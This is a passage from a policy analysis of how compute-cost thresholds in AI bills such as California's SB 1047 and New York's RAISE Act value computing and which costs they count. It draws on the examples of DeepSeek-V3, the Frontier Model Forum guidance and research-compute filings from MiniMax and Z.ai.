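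It is also unclear whether "cloud compute" meant the chip the developer used or cloud computing in general. This matters most for chips with one seller. AWS lists its own Trainium2 chip at $2.235 an hour, but one seller's price is hardly a market average. Google's early TPUs had the same problem. A developer could price its operations on a common chip such as the H100, but then it would be valuing hardware it never used.

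An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have made prices easier to find. It required companies operating large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule, but allowed free or discounted access for public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers, according to the Assembly committee's June analysis. The August *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* does not list this requirement.

### Prices at the start of training

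Fixing the price at the start of training let a developer determine whether the bill would cover a model before committing the chips. Later price changes couldn't move the model into or out of the bill's scope during the run. The June amendments had referred more loosely to an assessment "at the time of training".

Whether the bill covers a model can still depend on when training starts. Narahari cites SemiAnalysis data showing that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 50% of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $95 million at the first price and $132 million at the second. The same training run could therefore have fallen outside the bill if it started in October but not if it started in March, regardless of the price in the developer's own contract.

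The bill did not define when training starts. A developer might run small tests for months before the main run, or return to a model after a break. The start date matters because these prices rose by nearly 40% in five months.

### Who would have checked

The developer would have assessed the cost itself, and the assessment only had to be reasonable. Most of the bill's checks applied only after a developer had determined that its model was covered, so they would not have caught a run mistakenly valued below the threshold. From 2026, an outside auditor would have examined developers of covered models every year, and a senior officer would have signed a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general. A company that valued its run at $95 million would not have had to meet either requirement, because its model would not have been covered.

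The attorney general could have sued a company that got this wrong, but would first have needed to know about the training run. The office might have learned of it from the cloud supplier, since operators of computing clusters would have had to keep records on customers using enough computing to train a covered model and assess whether those customers planned to deploy one. According to the August summary, however, operators would not have had to give the customer records themselves to the attorney general. If a developer used its own data centre, there would have been no supplier to keep such records.

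A developer would have had another reason to choose a low price, because the penalties also depended on cost. The Assembly committee's June analysis puts the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. As thezvi reads them, the June amendments based this cost on average compute prices instead of the developer's own claims, to guard against "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of hiding profits through accounting.

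If so, the choice of market affected penalties more than coverage. A run of 10^26 FLOP passes the $100 million test at both $1.49 and $7.50 an hour, but the maximum penalty for a first violation is about $10 million at the lower price and $52 million at the higher one. According to the August summary, the final bill limited most fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

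### The $10 million test for fine-tuning

The bill had to specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on additional data) becomes responsible for the result. As of early June, a company took over responsibility if it used more than 25% of the computing that went into the original model. This required the original developer to tell others how much computing it had used.

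Later that month, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP replaced the share, and the final text added a second test, a cost above $10 million, again at average market prices. A company that met both tests became the developer of a new covered model. In the August summary's simpler description, anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of computing had no obligations under the bill.

That was true, but the dollar figure would have made almost no difference at first. On the assumptions used for the table, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million GPU-hours, which cost $31 million at $1.49 an hour and $70 million at $3.38. The price would have to fall below 48 cents an hour before the $10 million test excluded anyone above the FLOP threshold.

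A company could try to stay below the threshold by sharing the work with others. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a developer would count only its own fine-tuning, because an open-source model might already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning. It adds that existing common-law standards would stop people from coordinating separate runs to evade the rule. The bill's definition of a person also included "group of persons acting in concert", which would have helped prevent evasion by both unrelated partners and companies in the same group.

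The dollar test left a gap in the definition of "covered model derivatives", which mattered because the original developer had duties concerning them. The definition included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but that clause also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was neither a new covered model nor, under that clause, a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting error, since the August summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model.

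### Inflation, cheaper chips and a limited agency

From 2026, the dollar figures would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, $100 million becomes about $116 million after five years. The adjustment would have tracked the prices households pay, which have little to do with the price of computing.

Once newer chips bring the cost of 10^26 FLOP below $100 million, the spending threshold determines the minimum compute for a covered model, and that minimum starts to rise. For example, suppose a run of that size costs $235 million today and the price of an operation falls by 30% a year. The run would cost about $81 million after three years and $39 million after five. By then, a model would need about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million, or 2.9 × 10^26 if the threshold rose with 3% annual inflation.

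The cost of 10^26 FLOP has not fallen as quickly as thezvi expected in a 2024 post, which predicted that it would probably drop below $100 million that year. In AWS's pricing example, a reserved H100 cost $3.93 an hour in March 2025 and $5.19 in August 2026. By October, AWS was charging $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs. At the August price, a run that would have cost $273 million in March 2025 would cost nearly a third more.

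Newer chips may not lower the cost of 10^26 FLOP either. AWS charged $12.355 an hour for a B200, the generation after the H100, or about 2.4 times the H100's price. The same computation that costs $360 million on H100s would cost $429 million on B200s if they were twice as fast, and $286 million if they were three times as fast. The money test therefore depends on how cloud companies price a new chip, and in a shortage they can keep much of the gain from its extra speed.

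To allow for changes in technology, the bill let the Government Operations Agency, a state department, replace the compute thresholds for training (10^26) and fine-tuning by regulation from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency didn't act, the original figures stayed in place. Only the legislature could change the cost thresholds of $100 million and $10 million.

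This protected small developers from an ambitious regulator, and the Assembly committee presented it as a reassurance. But the agency could raise the threshold freely and lower it only so far. At $3.38 an hour, $100 million buys about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agency had decided that models of 10^25 FLOP were dangerous and set its threshold there, as the EU has, models between 10^25 and 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP would still have been exempt. As computing became cheaper, $100 million would have bought more FLOP, and the exemption would have covered larger models.

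### The veto

The Senate approved the final version of SB 1047 by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the key question was whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He thought a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

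Newsom's concern about smaller models had merit. Unlike President Biden's executive order, SB 1047 did not set a lower threshold for biological models, so a specialised model that cost a small fraction of $100 million to train could have been dangerous in biology and remained outside the bill.

Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The bill's sponsors called it a setback for responsible development worldwide, because 32 of the Forbes top 50 AI companies were based in California (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Newsom had described other AI bills that year as thoughtful. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi replied that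 SB 1047 was by far the most thoughtful of them and was above all about transparency and accountability.

The Assembly committee's analysis already contained a more direct answer to Newsom. Size decided only which developers had to assess their models, and the ban on release depended on what the assessment found. Some test of size was hard to avoid because the bill's duties began before there was a model to evaluate. Newsom's objection was stronger as a criticism of leaving some models out than of how the bill treated the models it covered.

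His objection applied to any threshold based on cost, whichever price it used, but lawmakers continued to use the market-price rule. New York's legislature passed its own version in 2025, and a federal bill introduced in July 2026 also values computing at market prices.

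## Early 2025: which costs count towards a model

SB 1047 fixed the price of an hour of computing but did not specify exactly which hours a developer had to count. Developers run many experiments before they train the model they release, and counting those experiments can change the total cost far more than a discount does. The issue drew wide attention in January 2025, after a Chinese company reported that it had trained a leading model for less than $6 million. According to TechSpot, the figure caused the stock market to fall sharply.

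### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, estimated its training costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying the GPU-hours for each stage of training by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
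| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They compute as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly.

The number of GPU-hours is easy to check. DeepSeek reported that 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 2.66 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI did the same calculation, but this only confirms that DeepSeek's figures are consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent check because it starts from the model's size. It predicts a similar total of about 2.5 million GPU-hours, but a cost of only $2.9 million. Most of the difference in cost comes from its lower implied price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

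DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and valued the hours at $2 each, as if it had rented them, much as SB 1047 would have required. At the $5.19 that AWS charged for a reserved H100 in August 2026, the same hours would cost $14.5 million. The price would have to reach about $36 an hour for V3 to cost $100 million.

V3 was also well below the compute thresholds. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

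### What the figure left out

Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek explained that the figure covered only the official training of V3. The figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see how much that part matters.

*How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that sceptics had a longer list of omitted costs: salaries, the purchase and labelling of data, failed training runs and other research. The objection about failed runs is weak for the final stage, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart from an earlier version of the model. But earlier attempts may have failed, and the $5.6 million would not include them.

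The largest alternative figure came from SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them. The server estimate alone is nearly 290 times DeepSeek's figure. But only part of it belongs to V3, because DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips and used them for financial trading and answering users' prompts as well as for training and research. A $100 million threshold falls between DeepSeek's figure and the server estimate.

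DeepSeek's table also has no line for an R1 model that DeepSeek used to pass reasoning skills to V3 through distillation during post-training. The European Commission's later guidelines exclude the computing used to create such a parent model, but a full count of DeepSeek's spending on the project would probably include at least some of it.

It is hard to decide even what counts as part of the final run. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes trials of four learning rates (settings that control how much a model changes at each step) during one stage of fine-tuning. Each trial used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so the four took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the team kept only one of the models, three-quarters of that computing went into versions it discarded.

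These sums are small, since all of Olmo 3's training would cost $2.75 million at the same price. The team preferred to report how long training took, partly because a single dollar figure based on pre-training leaves out such trials and the repeated testing between stages. Months of earlier research can cost far more than these trials, so whether a threshold counts research matters more than whether it counts the trials.

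### Counting the whole project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed seven principles for deciding which costs and compute count towards a model. In the first version, dated 21 February 2025, a developer counts all of a project's costs and compute, including failed branches, which are versions of the model that it started training and then abandoned. A later version counts only what lies upstream of the final system. This seems to exclude abandoned branches, although the paper still criticises other guidance for excluding them.

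Several of the principles would make it harder to hide spending. Formal partners count as one developer, so two companies couldn't split a $120 million project and each report $60 million. DeepSeek and High-Flyer would presumably also count together, whatever price one charged the other for chips. It is less clear whether a cloud company that has invested in a developer is a partner or just a supplier.

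That uncertainty matters less for a single project because another principle lets developers use reasonable estimates, provided they estimate at market value. Credits, subsidies and internal transfers therefore have as little effect as they would have had under SB 1047. Computing is easy to value because someone usually rents out something similar. Private data is harder to value if its owner has never sold it.

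Free, open resources that already exist don't count unless the developer recently released them itself. A start-up that builds on another company's open model can leave out what that company spent. Without the exception for a developer's own recent releases, a company could spend $90 million on a base model, publish it, spend $20 million improving it a month later and report only $20 million instead of $110 million. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 soon after releasing V3 as an open model, so a figure for R1 would have to include V3's $5.6 million.

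Casper and colleagues would also require itemised reports instead of a single total. DeepSeek's table, for example, lists hours and price separately, so anyone who thinks $2 an hour is too low can substitute another price. From the $5.6 million total alone, a regulator couldn't tell whether a low figure came from few hours or a low hourly price.

Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, and passing either one would be enough to cover a developer. Under SB 1047's combined test, a model trained with a high operation count could avoid coverage if its cost was low.

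Under the remaining principles, activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society don't count, so that a threshold doesn't discourage them. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests might not qualify for this exclusion, because it may also make the model a better product. Lawmakers would also have to update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

The table applies the February 2025 version to a hypothetical start-up.

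| Item | Cash the start-up pays | Market value | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, at a discount | $40 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Private synthetic data, made with cloud credits | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
| Abandoned versions of the model, trained with credits | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Fine-tuning that a formal partner pays for | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
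| Another company's free open model | $0 | $30 million | $0 |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Total | $45 million | $150 million | $115 million |

The start-up passes a $100 million threshold even though it paid only $45 million in cash. If the abandoned versions don't count, as the later text of the paper suggests, the total falls to $95 million, below the threshold. A dispute about which versions the start-up abandoned could decide whether a law applies.

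The full count is also harder to audit than a single training run. Engineers don't always know which project an experiment will end up serving, and a shared cluster may run dozens of experiments at once. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares measuring compute with financial accounting, where common standards let outsiders compare companies' books. Computing has no such standard, so it is difficult to audit how much a developer used and for what.

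### The industry's narrower count

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, had already published guidance in May 2024. Its *Issue Brief* covers only operations, not cost. It recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them.

Counting only the released version makes sense if the only purpose is to estimate what a model can do. But a developer that trains five versions and releases the best also learns from the other four. If each version takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Forum counts 3 × 10^25, while counting all five gives 1.5 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold. The European Commission's approach lies in between, since it includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is later rejected, but not compute used in failed experiments.

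The Forum also excludes recomputation. To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating all of them adds roughly a third to the number of operations, so training a model counted at 8 × 10^25 FLOP under the Forum's method could take almost 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The Forum excludes the extra operations on the grounds that they save memory without making the model more capable. But they still use chip time, which the cloud company charges for.

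The Forum also recommends letting developers calculate operations either from the model's design, which is more precise, or by multiplying chip time by peak speed, without adjusting for utilisation. For V3, the first method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second, using the H100's peak speed, gives 9.9 × 10^24, three times as much and just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit number format, for which the chips have a higher peak speed, and using that speed could put V3 above the threshold. The Forum suggests the second method mainly for initial screening, where it works reasonably well because it errs on the high side.

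The Forum's other allowances matter less. Developers could leave out small parts of the calculation if doing so changed the total by less than 5%. If they made several variants of one base model, they would report only the best variant in a given period, such as six months. Each rule has a technical justification, but nearly all of them reduce what the Forum's members have to count or report.

### Models built on other companies' models

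The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thinks that no accounting rule can divide costs fairly. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that cost tests made sense when one company trained a whole model, but that several companies now often contribute. They ask what developer A has spent if it pays $10 million for fine-tuning and builds on pre-training that cost developer B $40 million. The question is fair, although the firm would benefit from the exemptions it wants because it invests in start-ups of the kind they would cover.

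The principles of Casper and colleagues settle most cases. If B is an unrelated company that had released its model for free, A counts $10 million. The project costs $50 million if A and B are formal partners, or if A itself recently released the base model. The difficult case is a private model that A licenses from B. A would presumably count the market value of the licence, but that may be much less than the cost of training the model.

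Appenzeller and Perault also describe an image generator that combines models from two other companies, and ask how its developer would find out what those companies had spent. The developer doesn't need to know if both models are free and open, and can require the figures by contract if the companies are partners. The industry's own guidance may be stricter here. When a developer combines separately trained models and trains them further together, the Forum treats the result as one model and counts all the computation, apparently including what was used to train the original models.

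Distillation supports a16z's argument better. Appenzeller and Perault discuss a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers from its own reasoning model. They estimate that the final run cost under $1,000, the research behind the answers cost millions of dollars, and all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek cost close to $1 billion.

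The lowest of these figures is plausible only if the answers were short. With 1,000 tokens per answer, the run takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 290 H100 hours at 40% of peak speed, and costs about $580 at $2 an hour. Reasoning models often write answers several times that length, which would bring the cost to a few thousand dollars. Either way, the training run is a tiny part of the total cost.

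The February 2025 principles exclude Meta's spending because Llama was already open and Meta wasn't a partner. They count DeepSeek's work on the answers because DeepSeek did it for its own project. The total would be in the millions, far more than $1,000, and higher still if DeepSeek also had to include the cost of the recent models that produced the answers.

The exemption for open models is fair to a small developer, but that developer may end up with a model as capable as one that cost far more to build from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) therefore proposes that regulators adjust the compute count when one model helps to train another, to account for savings of up to about ten times. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then count as if it had used 2 × 10^26. Much of the disagreement about shared models comes from using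 one threshold to find both capable models and companies that can afford compliance. The adjustment suits the first purpose, but for the second it would bring in developers whose main advantage was someone else's spending.

Appenzeller and Perault have a stronger argument about research costs. They estimate that as much as 90% of the real cost of developing a model comes before the final run. If all of that counts, they say, a $100 million threshold will cover many young companies that have raised money to spend on research. They prefer to measure revenue. But a law could keep a spending threshold and meet their objection by counting only training costs or raising the figure.

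### How much of the spending final runs account for

When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so leaving out the rest made little difference to a count. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3, which used about 96% of its reported GPU hours for pre-training. But those reported hours cover only the training of the model itself and exclude the experiments that came before it.

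Evidence on those experiments was scarce until two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their filings disclosed what they had spent on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those amounts with the estimated cost of training each company's released models, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

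| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

Both Chinese companies are well above a $100 million threshold if all research compute counts, but far below it if only final runs count, even without dividing the cost among their models. OpenAI as a company exceeds the threshold either way, although a per-model test would need a separate figure for each of its models.

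The estimates are rough, particularly for final runs. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later. They estimated the operations behind each model and assumed prices mostly between $1.50 and $3 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, with a central estimate of $18 million. Without the Hailuo 02 family of models, the share falls to about 12%. Even if Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, MiniMax's final runs would total about $65 million, still below the threshold. Epoch AI published the analysis in its newsletter for more informal work, as Denain and Wu's own view.

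The percentages also compare what the companies reported spending on research compute with final runs valued at an assumed market price. If MiniMax rented its chips at half that price, its final runs cost it about $16 million, or 11% of its research compute. Z.ai's $216 million is probably too low, because its disclosed figure covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not the research use of hardware it owns. OpenAI's $5 billion is more than the $4 billion that press reports gave for training and research together, perhaps because those reports included only one year's share of some research costs.

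None of this is likely to reverse the main result. MiniMax's final runs would reach $100 million only if the estimate were too low by a factor of three, and Z.ai's only if its estimate were too low by a factor of nearly four.

The result would be different under a law like SB 1047, which also required 10^26 FLOP. At the midpoints of the assumed price and efficiency ranges, about $2.12 an hour and 23% of peak speed, $141 million buys around 5 × 10^25 FLOP and $216 million around 8 × 10^25. Neither company would reach 10^26 even if every experiment counted towards the FLOP total as well as the cost. The real totals may well be lower, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds, which would cover both companies on cost alone.

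Research spending may also depend on how much a company can learn from its rivals. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction is right. If it is, a broad count still favours companies that follow others, because it includes their own experiments but not the research elsewhere that saved them from running more.

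A law that counts research compute must also specify which model the research belongs to. MiniMax spent about $109 million on computing outside its final runs. If that spending were split equally among four models, each would be assigned about $27 million, and none would pass $100 million unless its own training cost at least $73 million. MiniMax passes the threshold only if the law adds up spending across the whole company. The law would then also need a way to divide spending among companies that work together.

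## Mid-2025: tests based on what a developer spends

SB 1047 applied its test to each model separately, so a company that trained five models for $90 million each would have had no covered models. In mid-2025, lawmakers and policy writers began to consider a developer's total spending instead. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that added up a developer's compute costs, and two proposals published on 7 July suggested thresholds of about $1 billion in annual research and development (R&D) spending.

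A company-wide total avoids having to assign experiments to particular models, which was the difficulty with MiniMax's research spending. But the law has to specify which companies to add together. If it counts what a developer "spends", it also has to specify whether that includes computing someone else supplied for free.

### New York's two tests

The New York Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill required "large developers" to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy before deploying a frontier model. It also required them to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological attack that killed or seriously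 injured at least 100 people.

Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047's penalties, the fines did not depend on the cost of training, so a developer could not reduce its fine by choosing a low price for its computing.

The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined an ordinary frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a compute cost above $100 million, much like SB 1047's definition of a covered model. It defined a large developer as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had "spent over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate" on training such models.

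The aggregate test added little. An ordinary frontier model costs more than $100 million by definition, so its developer would normally pass the test with that model alone. Models below the frontier definition didn't count towards the total, so the company with five $90 million models would have had a total of zero in New York, just as it would have had no covered model in California.

The total also had no time limit, so a developer that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models stayed above the threshold even if it never trained another one.

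### The final run, at published prices

The bill defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The developer had to calculate it from a reasonable assessment of the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training.

New York's version of that rule was slightly more precise than California's. The word "published" excluded confidential contracts, so large private discounts could not lower the average. The reference to the United States excluded cheaper foreign rates, such as AWS's $4.72 an hour for an H100 in London. But like SB 1047, the bill didn't specify whether to use hourly rates or the lower rates for long commitments. Zvi, who wrote about SB 1047 as thezvi, still called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

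Counting only the final run made a much larger difference than the choice of prices. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, a developer that spent $1 billion on research compute would have spent $96 million on final runs. It would not have been a large developer even if all $96 million had gone into one model.

The bill didn't define "final training run", so it was unclear whether it included later fine-tuning. It also didn't limit the count of operations to the final run, so a developer might have had to include the computing used to generate training data when checking whether its model exceeded 10^26 operations, but leave it out when checking the $100 million threshold.

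### Whether free computing is "spent"

Suppose a cloud company gives a start-up all the computing for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and takes nothing in return. At $3.38 an hour, the computing is worth about $235 million. It is unclear whether the start-up has "spent" more than $100 million.

There is a good argument that it has. The bill defined compute cost using market prices, so "spent" may only identify whose training runs to add up. The market-price rule also ignored discounts, so the legislature can't have expected the total to match what developers paid.

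The opposite reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. To spend money is to pay it, and the definition begins with a cost "incurred to pay for compute". Market prices would then be used to measure the cost only if the developer had paid something. On this reading, the start-up's model would not even be a frontier model, because its compute cost would be zero.

That reading has an odd result. The start-up's figure would be zero if it paid nothing, but $235 million if it paid one cent an hour, or about $690,000 in total, because it would then have incurred a cost, which would be recalculated at published prices.

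The payment reading might also exempt companies that train on their own chips, since they pay no one for computing by the hour. Buying chips could count as paying for computing, but a subsidiary using its parent's chips hasn't bought any. Exempting such companies would defeat the purpose of the bill, which one of its sponsors described in a New York State Senate press release as requiring safety plans from "the largest companies".

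The market-value reading is therefore better, though not certain. A company facing a $10 million fine would have pointed out that the legislature could have written "used computing worth over $100 million".

Investor credits are an easier case than gifts, because a start-up that issues shares in return for credits has given up something valuable and so has arguably paid for the computing on either reading. A government grant of computing time is closer to a gift. Like SB 1047, the bill also counted a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. If the cloud company and the start-up trained the model together, the state might have treated them as one developer and counted the cloud company's costs too. An ordinary supply contract would probably not have been enough to make them one developer.

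The courts are unlikely to settle the question, because in 2026 New York replaced the compute-based definition with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

### The $5 million test for distilled models

The bill also treated some distilled models as frontier models. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. To qualify, the smaller model needed a compute cost above $5 million and had to be distilled from an ordinary frontier model, not from another distilled model.

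No minimum number of operations applied to the smaller model. At $3.38 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys about 1.5 million GPU-hours. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2% of the ordinary threshold.

Even so, few distilled models would have reached $5 million, because the test covered only their own final run. That run cost at most a few thousand dollars for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model. Zvi, relying on an estimate by OpenAI's o3-pro model, thought that probably no existing distilled model had cost $5 million. o3-pro also predicted that about six companies besides the leading developers would pass $5 million by 2029.

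Passing the $5 million test would not have made those companies large developers, however. A company that distilled one model for $6 million would have trained a frontier model, but it would have needed 17 at that price to bring its total spending on frontier models above $100 million. The $5 million test therefore mattered mainly to companies that were already large developers, which would also have had to apply their safety protocols to distilled models that cost more than $5 million.

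An earlier version, which readers quoted in comments on Zvi's post, counted any distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost, and put the $5 million test in the definition of a large developer. One reader worried about a hedge fund with an expensive set of specialised models whose intern spent a few hundred dollars distilling a large Llama model. After the $5 million test moved into the definition of a frontier model, the intern's model would no longer count as one.

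### Universities and buyers of models

Accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers to the extent that they engaged in academic research. A university could therefore accept any amount of donated computing for research without valuing it. The exemption would not have covered a university training a model for commercial use. It also didn't mention independent research institutes or companies working with a university.

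The bill had a separate rule for model transfers. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer regardless of its own spending. A company that bought a $200 million model for $1 would have taken on the duties without having spent anything on computing.

The rule made it harder to escape the duties by training a model in one company and moving it to a sister company with no compute costs. But a developer could also have used the rule to move the duties away from its main business, by transferring every right to a new company with few assets. The new company would then have been responsible for the safety protocol and any fines, and the bill didn't require it to have enough money to meet those obligations. A licence would not have had this effect, since the original developer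 would have kept some of its rights.

### A threshold of $1 billion a year

The bill counted a company's spending only after it had trained a particular kind of model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that regulation start with the company instead. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper on 7 July. Dean Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

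They had two main reasons. First, training compute had become a weaker guide to capability, because OpenAI's o1 improved through reinforcement learning and by using more compute when answering a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Second, some risks came from a company's conduct, such as failing to protect an important algorithm from theft or to vet employees who might sabotage its systems.

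Their illustrative law would cover any individual or entity that had spent "more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on AI R&D, or planned to spend that much in the current year. It defines this R&D as "any activity intended to develop or train one or more advanced artificial intelligence models", where the models use extensive and diverse data and the developer aims for broad abilities comparable to human reasoning. The total includes salaries, data and experiments, so nobody has to identify the final training run. Because planned spending counts, the law can apply to a developer before it has spent the money.

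Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested several variants. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine compute and R&D tests and require a developer to meet either or both. They could also cover any developer that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP or $100 million, and regulate the company's activities as a whole.

The illustrative text has no rule for valuing computing that a developer doesn't pay for. Unlike New York's bill, it doesn't refer to market prices, so "spent" is more likely to have its ordinary meaning of money actually paid. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical developer that gets half its computing free. At market prices, the developer uses $180 million of computing for the final run of one model and $620 million for experiments. It also pays $400 million in cash for staff and data. The model takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

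| Test | Free computing counts at market value | Free computing doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, more than $100 million on final runs | $180 million, covered | $90 million, not covered |
| All R&D, more than $1 billion a year | $1.2 billion, covered | $800 million, not covered |
| Compute only, assuming the same $1 billion figure | $800 million, not covered | $400 million, not covered |

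A compute-only test is more sensitive to gifts of computing because it doesn't count salaries or data costs. If all the computing were free, this developer would still have $400 million of R&D spending but no compute spending.

The text also leaves open whether to count the purchase price of a developer's own chips or only their depreciation. If a company buys $1.2 billion of chips for AI research, the purchase price alone passes the threshold that year, but depreciation spread evenly over four years adds $300 million a year.

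### Splitting the spending among several companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated the objection that a developer could divide its R&D among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. They replied that other areas of law already deal with such arrangements, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. They pointed to veil piercing, consolidation in bankruptcy, the integrated-enterprise test and bank control rules. All four can legally link separate companies in some circumstances, but a discount from an independent investor is a different problem because it lowers a developer's spending without dividing its R&D.

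Veil piercing lets a court disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *Walkovszky v Carlton*, a New York case about a taxi fleet divided among ten companies, each with two cabs and, allegedly, only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. A man injured by one of the cabs sued the companies and their shareholder, William Carlton. Judge Fuld (1966) wrote that courts disregard the corporate form when necessary "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity".

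The court accepted that the ten companies might be one enterprise and therefore liable for one another's debts. But it dismissed the claim against Carlton because the complaint didn't adequately allege that he was running the business in a personal capacity. The court said that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature had to change it.

Judge Keating's dissent is more useful for a spending threshold. He relied on a US Supreme Court decision that held a company's shareholders liable, even though they had acted in good faith, because their arrangement would otherwise have defeated a banking law. A court could apply similar reasoning to a laboratory that divides its R&D budget among three companies to avoid regulation.

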